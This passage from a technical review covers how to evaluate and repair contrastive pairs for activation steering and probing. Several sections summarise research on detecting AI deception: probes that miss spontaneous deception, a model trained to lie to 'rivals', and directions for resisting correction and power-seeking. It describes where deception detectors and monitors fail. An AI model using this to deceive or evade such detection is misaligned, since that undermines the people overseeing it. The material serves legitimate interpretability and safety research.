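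In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a finer version for multiple-choice answers, called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. They built directions from questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each direction fixed, reassigned the letters, and asked the same kind of question. If A now means "expected", a direction that captures social approval should favour A, whereas one that captures the old letter should still favour C.

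Steering mostly followed the answer letters rather than their meanings. Averaged over four models, it shifted the log-likelihood margin by 4.63 under the original assignment of letters to meanings. Under the five other assignments, it shifted the margin between the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13 and the margin between the intended meanings by −0.97 to 2.18. A larger test also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In all four models, the effect followed the letter, or the symbol that replaced it, more than the option's position, although the effect was weaker with the new symbols. In Qwen, the meaning had a larger effect than the letter.

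Gao and colleagues found that a small part of the steering vector produces almost all of the letter effect. They identified the directions in activation space that most affect the model's choice between letters, then split the steering vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. A cosine with the mean is therefore a poor guide to the effect of steering, since a component that barely changes the cosine can account for most of that effect.

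Taking activations before the model had processed the answer options nearly removed the letter effect, which fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. But it didn't produce a good direction for social approval, because the effect on meaning was already small and fell from 0.017 to 0.007.

These directions came from sets where each meaning always had the same letter, so counterbalancing should prevent much of the problem. The results also varied by task. On an entailment benchmark, the directions followed the letters more than the meaning on average, though Qwen was again an exception. On a set of statements about good and bad actions, they followed the meaning under every assignment. A researcher can't tell in advance which of the two a direction will follow, but can test it without any new pairs.

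Even with the letters reassigned, the model is still choosing from a list. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 models, using multiple-choice questions and responses in the model's own words. The hallucination vector increased hallucination on both. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on written responses. The sycophancy vector made written responses more sycophantic but shifted the multiple-choice margin slightly away from sycophancy. The evidence that sets of 250 multiple-choice pairs, including Braun's, produce good steering comes mostly from multiple-choice answers.

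### Choices that create a result

Steering strength, layer and scoring method can all make one direction look better than another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured how much such choices matter in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered the models toward concepts such as Paris and recorded how much more likely related words became. When they used the same multiplier for every model, larger Qwen models seemed easier to steer.

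The multiplier was the first problem. The same setting moved activations by 12% of their length in one model and 27% in another. Wu and colleagues replaced it with

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

so that every model moved by the same fraction $c$ of its activation's length. They also compared the target with a rival concept, and chose the layer and strength on concepts they didn't use for the final scores. Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer clear. The effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Correcting any one of the three choices was enough to remove the apparent growth, though the interval leaves room for a moderate trend.

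Differences in vector length can also distort a multitrait-multimethod matrix based on steering effects. If honesty vectors from one format are twice as long as those from another, applying the same multiplier to both makes the first format look better.

The audit also shows how selecting by a statistic can shape the result. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell. When they used a criterion that allowed curves, they found neurons in every model that respond most to some middle value. Similarly, if a researcher selects pairs by item-rest agreement and then finds that the trait has a single direction, that finding partly reflects the selection rule. Unselected pairs from a format not used in the selection provide a fairer test.

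### Using a human theory as the standard

Some theories of human traits make precise predictions about many traits at once. Shalom Schwartz's theory of values arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting values such as self-direction and conformity far apart. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors have the same arrangement. They used a version of the theory with 20 values, so neighbours are 18 degrees apart and the predicted similarity of two values $k$ steps apart is $\cos(18^\circ k)$. Each contrastive pair had one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral about it.

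Before computing cosines, they subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. This removes what the vectors share, which probably includes a contrast between expressing a value and expressing none. In a Qwen base model with 9 billion parameters, the similarities between difference-in-means vectors then correlated with the theory at 0.46. The best method reached 0.51, and plain activations, without any contrast, reached 0.22.

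Vectors trained directly to make the desired answers more likely reached only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered their own target values about as well. This difference showed up when Abootorabi and colleagues measured each vector's effect on the other 19 values, and testing only the target value would have missed it. Vectors with a more accurate arrangement tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken conflicting ones.

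The published significance level, below one in ten trillion, overstates the evidence because the calculation treats the 190 cosines as independent, though they come from only 20 vectors. Some of the agreement could also come from shared material, because one argument can express several neighbouring values. Using examples with a single label as far as possible lowered the correlations without changing the overall pattern. A steering vector can have the right neighbours after the researcher subtracts the common part and still fail the competing-target test when the common part is left in, as the framework vectors did.

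A match with a human theory is encouraging, but a mismatch is hard to interpret because the theory describes people, and a model might organise values differently. Vectors from instruction-tuned Qwen matched Schwartz's circle less well, with a correlation of 0.24 for the difference in means. The pairs may have worked less well in that model, or instruction tuning may have changed how it represents values. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Abootorabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which causal links between values in language models differed from the human ones but were still useful for steering with fewer side effects.

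The human questionnaires used as a standard may not be valid either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A set of pairs shouldn't fail because it disagrees with a questionnaire that hasn't been properly validated.

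This objection is strong against predictions based on findings about people. Self-directed people tend to value conformity less, for example, but a model could differ without any fault in the pairs. The objection is weak against predictions that follow from the meaning of the trait. A lie is still a lie when the options swap letters, so a direction that fails this test isn't measuring honesty in any system. The decision to rewrite the pairs should depend on predictions based on meaning, and those based on findings about people are better treated as questions about the model.

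A test can also use the model's own responses as its standard. In the competing-target test, each model separated Kantian from utilitarian reasoning when prompted. The vectors' failure therefore can't be due to the models not distinguishing the frameworks in their responses, even if they represent them in a way a philosopher wouldn't recognise.

### Different directions with the same effect

Even a direction that passes these tests may not be the only one that would. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a short proof. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's next-token scores is roughly $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

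$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and adding $v_0$ changes the direction without changing the output. There would be infinitely many steering vectors with the same effect, and no experiment on the outputs could pick out the one that represents honesty.

The proof is sound for a single prompt, provided such a $v_0$ exists. But $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, and a vector would have to satisfy the condition for every prompt to be undetectable. The estimate of how many harmless directions exist is based on how little activations vary along them, but low variation doesn't show that a push along those directions has no effect.

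*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* tested five traits, such as formality and sentiment, with 50 pairs each in two models. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed classifier scores for the trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. In one case, the difference in means and the first principal component gave similar sentiment scores even though their cosine was −0.54. But in a further test on the Qwen model, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the next-token scores 85 to 105% as much as the original steering had. The results are therefore better evidence that a trait classifier fails to detect large changes than that the vectors are equivalent.

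The argument still limits what a matrix of cosines can establish. Two honesty directions from different formats might have a cosine of 0.2 and still have nearly the same effects, if most of each vector's length lies in directions that don't affect the model's behaviour. Gao's letter component is the opposite case, where a small part of the vector had nearly all of the measured effect.

A researcher should therefore fill in the matrix a second time, using effects instead of cosines. To test steering, they would apply each direction at a comparable strength and score every response for every trait. To test detection, they would run all the directions over the same texts and correlate the scores. If the two honesty directions both raise honesty and don't change politeness, the pairs from both formats work as intended, whatever the cosine between the directions. This result would not single out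 either direction as the model's own representation of honesty.

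## Finding pairs that predict the opposite of what they should

Pairs can shift a direction toward predicting the opposite of its criterion in three ways. In a swapped pair, the labels are switched. A contrary pair has the right labels, but the model represents its two sides in the opposite order from the other pairs. In a reversed set, the labels are right and the pairs agree with one another, but the direction they produce predicts the opposite of the criterion.

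### What agreement can and can't catch

Item-rest agreement finds swapped pairs easily. In a set of 48 pairs with an average cosine of 0.1, a sound pair scores about 0.29 and a swapped one about −0.29. Rereading the pair then confirms the mistake.

A contrary pair can also score below zero, but rereading it reveals no error. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an example from Bürger and colleagues. They found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general difference between true and false, $g$, with a part $p$ that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. If $p$ only changes sign with negation, an affirmative pair gives $g + p$, and a negated pair, such as "Paris is not in Germany" against "Paris is not in France", gives $g - p$.

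If $p$ is perpendicular to $g$ and has twice its squared length, and 90% of the pairs are affirmative, then, ignoring noise, the affirmative pairs have a cosine of 0.99 with the mean and the negated pairs have a cosine of −0.23. With equal numbers of both kinds, $p$ cancels out of the mean and every pair has a cosine of 0.58 with it. The negated pairs look reversed only because the set has too few of them, and deleting them would leave a direction that depends even more on negation.

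Agreement scores can identify swapped and contrary pairs only when those pairs are a minority. If most pairs have swapped labels, the sound pairs get the negative scores, just as they get negative discriminations in an item response model. Reversing the sign of every difference vector leaves all the scores unchanged, so they can't be used to detect a set in which every pair is reversed.

In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed differences in means for single attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Some of these vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but adding them made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them made it express the concept more. The reversal held on average across questions and usually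 grew steadily with steering strength.

Torop and colleagues can identify an inverted vector without generating text. They steer one head and measure the response of later heads that also detect the concept. A normal vector raises the later heads' scores, and an inverted one lowers them. In 27 of 30 experiments, using this test to choose each vector's sign improved a multi-head steering method by 0.9% to 138%. A single head's output is a small part of a layer's activation, so the result doesn't show how often a direction built from the whole activation is inverted.

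### Removing pairs and rebuilding the direction

The direct test of a pair is to leave it out and see whether the direction gets better:

1. Choose a criterion and collect held-out cases that played no part in building the direction or choosing its layer.
2. Build the direction from all the pairs and score it on those cases.
3. Remove one pair, or one cluster of similar pairs, rebuild the direction and score it again on the same cases.
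4. Put the pair or cluster back and repeat with the next one.
5. Check the most harmful ones on a second collection of held-out cases.

No published study appears to have done this for individual contrastive pairs, but the arithmetic for a difference in means is simple. With $v$ as the mean of $N$ difference vectors, removing pair $i$ gives

$$v_{-i} = v - \frac{d_i - v}{N-1}$$

Let $S(v)$ be the held-out score. The influence of pair $i$ is the score with the pair minus the score without it. If $S$ changes smoothly, this is approximately

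$$I_i = S(v) - S(v_{-i}) \approx \frac{\nabla S(v)\cdot(d_i - v)}{N-1}$$

where $\nabla S(v)$ is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A pair with positive influence helps.

For a detector, a convenient score is the separation between held-out positive and negative cases. Let $\delta$ be the difference between their average activations and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class. Then

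$$S(v) = \frac{v\cdot\delta}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = v^\top\Sigma v$$

which is $d'$ with its sign kept, so a backward detector gets a negative score. Working out the gradient gives

$$I_i \approx \frac{1}{(N-1)\,\sigma}\Big(d_i\cdot\delta - \beta_i\,(v\cdot\delta)\Big), \qquad \beta_i = \frac{d_i^\top\Sigma v}{\sigma^2}$$

The term $d_i\cdot\delta$ is the pair's own gap, or how much higher the positive cases score than the negative ones when scored with this pair's difference vector alone. The slope $\beta_i$ comes from regressing the pair's scores on the whole direction's scores within each class. A pair helps if its own gap is larger than this regression predicts.

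Suppose the whole direction has a gap of 2 and $\sigma = 1$, and a pair in a set of 48 has a slope of 0.5. The pair helps only if its own gap exceeds 1. With a gap of 0.6, its influence is about −0.009, even though its vector points the right way. With a gap of −0.6, its influence is −0.034, and the pair is reversed on this criterion.

Negative influence is therefore weak evidence of a reversal. Multiplying $v$ by a positive number doesn't change $S$, and it follows that the approximate influences of all the pairs add up to zero. Even an excellent set contains pairs with negative influence, unless every influence is zero. A rule that deleted all of them could easily remove half the set. It is better to record each pair's own gap and the score of the whole direction as well, because together with agreement they distinguish the kinds of reversal:

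| Kind of pair | Item-rest agreement | The pair's own gap | Score of the whole direction | On rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Positive | Positive | Positive | Looks right |
| Swapped, in a mostly sound set | Negative | Negative | Positive | Labels are wrong |
| Contrary, in a mostly sound set | Usually negative | Negative on most cases, positive on cases like itself | Positive | Looks right |
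| Part of a reversed set | Positive | Negative | Negative | Looks right |

Removing pairs one at a time also fails to reveal a reversed set, because the remaining pairs still point the same way. The researcher can detect the reversal from the score of the whole direction, provided they keep its sign.

For steering, $S$ can be the average log-probability margin on held-out questions when the researcher adds the direction at a fixed length. One backward pass per question gives the gradient with respect to the steering vector. The dot product of this gradient with each pair's difference vector estimates that pair's influence without a separate steering run. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the researcher should still remove the worst pairs and run the steering test.

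### Noise, many comparisons and clusters

Removing one pair from a large set hardly changes the vector's direction. The vector lengths in Braun's sets of 250 pairs imply that removing a typical pair would turn the direction by about 0.4 degrees for the behaviours that steered best and about 0.9 degrees for those that steered worst. Each pair matters more in a small set, but the direction also depends more on which pairs happened to be sampled. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors from 5 to 30 random samples varied so widely that the variation hid the differences between prompt formats.

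Removing a pair and checking whether the direction improves may not reveal even a swapped pair. If one of 48 pairs with an average cosine of 0.1 between them has swapped labels, removing it raises the direction's expected cosine with the underlying trait from 0.911 to 0.916. Most criteria are too noisy to show that change, whereas item-rest agreement differs by almost 0.6 between the swapped pair and a sound one.

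A pair's own gap is noisy too, with a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations when each class has 100 held-out cases. If all 250 pairs are sound and have a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations, about 4 will still appear reversed by chance. Testing all 250 influences at the usual 5% level would also flag about 12 pairs even if none had any effect. Chance partly determines which pairs look worst, so the improvement from removing them will look too large on the cases used to choose them.

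Clusters are steadier. Removing $m$ pairs with an average difference vector $\bar d$ changes the direction by

$$v_{-C} - v = -\frac{m}{N-m}\,(\bar d - v)$$

If 20 of 250 pairs share a fault, removing all 20 changes the direction about 20 times as much as removing one, and the accidental features of the individual pairs partly average out. The random variation in the model's responses stays about the same, so the larger effect is easier to detect. With 200 scored responses per removal, testing ten clusters also takes 2,000 responses instead of the 50,000 needed to test all 250 pairs individually.

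The researcher should cluster the pairs before looking at the criterion, grouping them by template, by cell of the table of specifications or by similarity of their difference vectors. Removing random groups of the same size a few hundred times gives a baseline, which is practical at least for a detector, where each removal takes almost no compute. A cluster is worth examining if removing it improves the score more than nearly all of the random removals do.

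Researchers who trace a model's behaviour to its training data face a harder version of this problem, because they would have to retrain the model after every removal. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each training example contributes to a concept direction's activation. Their fastest approximation is the dot product of the example's activation and the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, and performed about as well in many settings. They also tested the rankings by removing examples and retraining, which was sensible given earlier work they cite, where large influence scores corresponded to negligible changes in behaviour.

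*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) presents the nearest published method for steering. It estimates how much training on each example would raise the probability of text that expresses a concept relative to text that doesn't, and gives influential examples more weight when computing the steering map. This improved on earlier maps for reducing toxicity, inducing concepts and increasing truthfulness. The influence scores ranked examples quite differently from activation-based scores, so agreement may be a poor substitute for influence. But the influence scores estimate the effect of training on an example, not the effect of leaving it out when computing a direction. The weights are also always positive, so the method can give a reversed example almost no weight but can't flip it.

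### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

The first detailed evidence of reversals came from test questions, not from the pairs used to build a vector. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model. For each test question, they measured the model's score for the positive answer minus its score for the negative one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to these values and called its slope the steerability. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that steering toward the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose the positive answer.

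Averaging the effects had hidden many of these questions. In several sets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable. Some of the variation followed the answer format, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the pairs between A and B and, where relevant, between "Yes" and "No". Steering usually worked better when "Yes" was the positive answer, while whether it worked better with A or B depended on the behaviour. Balancing can't prevent these differences, because the model may respond more strongly to the same vector when the positive answer is "Yes".

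The sets that steered well in one model mostly steered well in the other (rank correlation 0.77). This suggests that the questions or the behaviours matter more than the model. Tan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the behaviours that were hard to steer had poor data, had no linear representation or consisted of several behaviours.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) repeated the test at a single strength with seven prompt formats. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the 36 behaviours. Cosines between vectors from different formats were as low as 0.07, but the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Changing the format is therefore unlikely to fix a set with many anti-steerable questions.

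Separation predicted steering across those 36 behaviours, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50, concludes that it is a poor predictor. In that study, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank with more examples, while steering improved. The two results may be compatible, because $d'$ adjusts for the spread of the activations and a raw difference doesn't. The disagreement is still a good reason to measure steering itself.

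An anti-steerable test question won't necessarily produce a contrary pair. A researcher could check by pairing the question's positive and negative answers and seeing whether their difference vector also points the wrong way, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

### When a direction follows the model's preferred answer

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* offers one explanation for why steering shifts the answers to some questions the wrong way. It proposes that directions for traits such as correctness largely track which answer is already more probable under the model. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, and its mass is their total probability.

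The steering test used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with questions about social bias and safety. The researchers built a vector for each topic by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, using only questions where the correct answer was already more probable. They then applied each vector to two groups of new questions, one where the correct answer was already more probable and one where the wrong answer was. Steering raised the probability of the correct answer more in the first group and that of the wrong answer more in the second.

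Probes showed a related effect. The researchers trained one group on pairs where the model strongly favoured the correct answer and another on pairs where it strongly favoured a wrong one, labelling the correct answer positive in both. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first group chose correct answers more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The second group did worse than the baseline.

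A probe can pick out correct answers even when its training labels have nothing to do with correctness. One probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the answer the model gave higher probability labelled positive. It chose the correct answer to 78% of science questions, against 50% for the baseline, because the model usually gives the correct answer the highest probability.

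Reversing the relation between correctness and probability in the source pairs also nearly reversed the direction of the steering vectors on a two-dimensional plot. The plot exaggerates the reversal if the vectors share a component outside those two dimensions. The probe results varied too. On maths problems that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in its own words, probes from the two kinds of pair chose the correct answer 79% and 71% of the time, so the second kind was worse but far from reversed.

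The model's preference between the two answers biases a set just as an unbalanced answer word does. If the model favours the correct answer in 90% of the pairs, four fifths of the preference's effect remains in the mean. Pairs where the model favours the wrong answer will then look contrary, although only they help to cancel that effect. Before dropping a contrary pair, a researcher should compute the unsteered model's margin for the correct answer over the wrong one. If most of the flagged pairs have negative margins, the set needs more pairs like them. The held-out cases also need both kinds of pair, because a direction that only tracks the model's preference will pass a test in which the model nearly always prefers the correct answer.

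### When the label coincides with something else

A set can also be reversed because its label matches another variable in every pair. Jayabahu shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change at random, so a probe can't succeed by learning an answer letter.

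With an ally, the true answer and the rewarded answer are always the same. A probe trained only on ally trials can learn either answer, and testing it on more ally trials can't show which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two answers are opposites, so a probe that tracks the rewarded answer scores false answers above true ones.

In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for predicting the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. The ally trials were a reversed set for this criterion, even though every label was correct. The model's activations still contained the true bit, but possibly just as a copy from the prompt. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels.

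Aliasing can cause a reversal but doesn't always. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, yet their probes, trained on ally trials, still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. In another test on one set of prompts, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but one scored 0.080 on the rival trials and the other scored 0.986. Testing on held-out cases of the same kind as the training pairs therefore can't show which probe to trust. A score below chance, such as the default deception probe's AUC of 0.374 on one dataset, also doesn't show that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

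Pairs made from an honest and a deceptive instruction have a similar problem. Their label records which instruction the model received, while the researcher wants to detect lying. If the model lies at rate $h$ under the honest instruction and $k$ under the deceptive one, with equal numbers of each, the two labels agree at rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-h) + k\big]$$

In one Llama model, the rates were 12% and 69%, so the labels agreed in 78% of cases. The labels agreed in all cases for a Gemma and a Qwen model, which followed both instructions every time. Pairs from a model that always obeys look the cleanest, but they can't be used to separate "told to lie" from "lying".

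The informative cases are those where the labels disagree, and there may be few of them. If the labels agree on 95% of trials, a researcher needs 500 trials to get 25 disagreements on average. If they agree on 99%, the researcher needs 2,500.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Spontaneous deception, in which a model deceives without being instructed to, makes a better criterion because an instruction can't explain the score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detectors that separated truthful responses from instructed deception with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but from spontaneous deception with AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.72. Spontaneous cases made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one, so an overall AUC would have hidden most of the failure. Some of the labels may also have been doubtful.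 One response labelled as spontaneous deception disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful response, and the detector gave the two almost equal scores.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got better transfer with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The spontaneous cases were responses to scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive, labelled by a judge model. The best probe trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. The spontaneous probe reached 0.999 on instructed deception.

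The instructed pairs failed at a finer distinction. A classifier trained on them to separate fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, though it labelled nearly all the honest responses correctly. Instructed pairs that work for one criterion can therefore fail for another, even in the same model.

### Choosing between detection and steering

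In some of Luikham's steering results, the ranking of the two kinds of data is reversed. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction raised the judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction did better, at 88 against 76. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. A probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of just 53% there, so a researcher who chose the token position by detection accuracy would have rejected it.

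Jayabahu found a similar split in a Gemma model that followed an instruction to lie to rivals. On rival trials where the bit was 1, steering at one layer with the mixed-trained direction moved the rate of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. The ally-trained direction, a much worse truth detector, moved it between 16% and 93%. A push toward the answer "1" would have the same effect on those trials, so neither result shows that the model uses the direction to represent truth.

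Some evidence for the split is weaker than it looks. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that probes for four values had cosine similarities near zero with the matching contrast directions. But it used persona prompts, rather than steering along those directions, to test whether each value can be increased without the others. The test therefore shows that the model can change which values it emphasizes, but not what the directions do.

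The most careful comparison is *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. It tests a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,v$$

where $v$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ the covariance within classes and $I$ the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points the same way as $v$. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula plays down dimensions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, which usually helps detection. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering directions lay closer to $v$ than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27 to 56% more strongly than $v$, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matched texts for probing and steering.

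Removing a swapped pair lengthens the difference in means, so steering at a fixed multiplier may have a larger effect just because the vector is longer. Before comparing the effects of the old and new directions, the researcher should adjust the steering strength until both have equal side effects, using the study's measure of how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences.

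The influence formula shows how one pair can help steering but harm detection. Suppose a pair's difference vector contains a topic that varies widely among new texts. The topic adds noise to a detector's scores, which lowers the pair's influence through the term with $\beta_i$. Steering adds the same vector to every text, so variation between texts brings no such penalty, and the pair may still strengthen the behaviour. A researcher who needs both a detector and a steering vector should therefore compute influence separately for each. If a pair harms only the detector, the researcher can drop it there and keep it in the steering vector.

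## Deciding whether to drop, rewrite or down-weight flagged pairs

The right repair for a flagged pair depends mainly on whether its fault shortens the vector or turns it toward another trait. Deleting the pair is the easiest option, but often not the best.

### A set of 100 pairs with two faults

In a hypothetical set of 100 honesty pairs with noise-free difference vectors, 75 pairs are sound, with vectors of length 1 along the target direction $t$. Ten are reversed, so their vectors have length 1 but point the opposite way. The other 15 are off-construct and contrast politeness instead of honesty. Their vectors have length 3 along a perpendicular direction $u$, perhaps because polite wording changes the activations more than honesty does.

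The vectors add up to $65t + 45u$, so the cosine between the difference in means and the target is

$$\frac{65}{\sqrt{65^2 + 45^2}} \approx 0.82$$

Item-rest agreement is 0.82 for the sound pairs and −0.83 for the reversed ones. For the off-construct pairs it is 0.54, entirely because they agree with one another. A rule that drops every pair with a negative score would find all the reversed pairs and none of the off-construct ones. This table compares that rule with other repairs:

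| Repair | Cosine with the target | Length along the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Drop the 10 reversed pairs | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Swap the sides of the reversed pairs | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Give the off-construct pairs half weight | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Scale every difference vector to length 1 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Scale every vector and swap the reversed pairs | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Drop the 15 off-construct pairs | 1.00 | 0.76 |

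Reversed pairs mainly shorten the vector, while off-construct pairs turn it away from the intended direction. Removing the off-construct pairs restores the direction completely, even with all ten reversed pairs still in the set.

Scaling works well here because the off-construct vectors are three times as long as the others. It also makes the off-construct pairs easier to find, since their item-rest agreement drops to 0.21 after scaling, while the sound pairs score 0.97. A researcher should therefore recompute the scores after scaling, before deciding which pairs to inspect.

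Scaling can also make the result worse. If the off-construct vectors had a length of one third, the unscaled mean would have a cosine of 0.997 with the target, and scaling would lower it to 0.97. Very short vectors are often mostly noise, which scaling amplifies. A compromise is to shorten any vector longer than the median to the median length and leave the rest unchanged.

The damage is also greater when the off-construct pairs share a trait. If the 15 pairs contrasted 15 different traits, all perpendicular to one another, the cosine with the target would be 0.98 without any repair. Similar faults therefore deserve more attention than the same number of unrelated ones.

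### Length and angle in real models

Anderson and colleagues found the same division between length and angle in their corruption experiments on three models. Swapping the labels on more than 20% of the pairs did substantial damage, partly because the experiments kept the steering strength tuned for the clean vector, so a shorter vector steered less. They note that retuning the strength would make steering almost immune to swapped labels. Shortening a detector's vector doesn't change its AUC, although any fixed threshold would need adjusting.

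Replacing some of the pairs with pairs for a different behaviour is more dangerous, because steering can then promote the second behaviour while still appearing to work on the first. Anderson and colleagues also gave the steered model 100 exam questions from MMLU, and corruption barely changed the scores. Tests of the target behaviour and general ability can therefore miss the problem, so the researcher has to measure the second behaviour directly. In a few tests on the Mistral and OLMo models, however, the second behaviour didn't increase.

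### Replacing the mean with a robust one

A robust mean is an average that a minority of bad data points can't move far. It reduces the influence of unusual activations without anyone deciding which pairs to delete. Of the robust means that Anderson and colleagues tried, the best came from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, give practical settings for it. For the $n$ activations on one side of the contrast, the steps are:

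1. Take half of the activations and divide them into ten groups. Average each group, then take the median of the ten averages separately in every coordinate. This gives a preliminary centre, $\kappa$.
2. Measure the distance of every activation from $\kappa$ and mark the furthest ones. The researcher chooses how many to mark, based on a guess at the share of bad data.
3. Take the activations that are neither marked nor part of the half used in step 1. Call this set $K$ and compute

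$$\hat\mu = \kappa + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in K}(x_i - \kappa)$$

Repeating this for the other side and subtracting one result from the other gives the direction.

A difference vector's distance from the mean can reveal faults that agreement does not. In the 100-pair set, the sound vectors lie 0.57 from the mean, the reversed ones 1.71 and the off-construct ones 2.63, so trimming the furthest 25 would remove exactly the 25 bad pairs. Real difference vectors also contain noise, which makes the three groups overlap.

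With up to 30% of the data replaced by random text, the Lee–Valiant direction steered as well as one built only from the clean pairs. With swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean direction except at 40% corruption, mostly because the method restored the vector's length. The method also removed most of the effect of mixing in pairs for an opposed behaviour, and it hardly changed the results on uncorrupted sets.

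These results are experimental, because the theory behind the method doesn't cover this use. Lee and Valiant assume independent samples from one distribution and treat deliberate corruption as a separate problem. Their theorem's guarantee requires tens of billions of samples even at the loosest settings it allows, though they made no effort to reduce the constants.

Step 1 also works less well when many pairs are bad. With 800 activations, each of the ten groups contains 40. If a fifth of the activations are bad, a typical group contains eight bad ones, so every group's average shifts, and so does the median. The formula then gives $\kappa$ at least half the weight. Anderson and colleagues describe their estimator slightly differently, as an average that gives distant activations less weight, so implementations may vary. A researcher can check an implementation by swapping a tenth of the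 pairs and measuring how much of the original direction it recovers.

Other robust means did worse, and most gave nearly the same direction as the ordinary mean. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, removes points until no axis has suspiciously high variance. Anderson and Phillips had found it the most consistent method on artificial data with a bell-shaped distribution, but it often found no outliers in the steering data. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the real data and the shortage of examples relative to dimensions. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the results barely changed with 8,068 training pairs instead of 800.

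They also tried computing the robust mean of the difference vectors, which usually removed less of the corruption than treating the two sides separately. A method that uses pairs therefore isn't automatically better at resisting bad pairs, even though the researcher needs the pairs to find out what went wrong.

### When the intruding trait resembles the target

Trimming by distance fails when the bad pairs are close to the good ones. In the Llama model, the direction for cooperating with other AI systems had a cosine of −0.67 with the direction for resisting correction and 0.80 with the direction for seeking power. At unit length, the cooperation vector would be 1.83 from the resisting-correction vector but only 0.63 from the power-seeking vector. Ordinary variation between examples can easily hide a gap that small.

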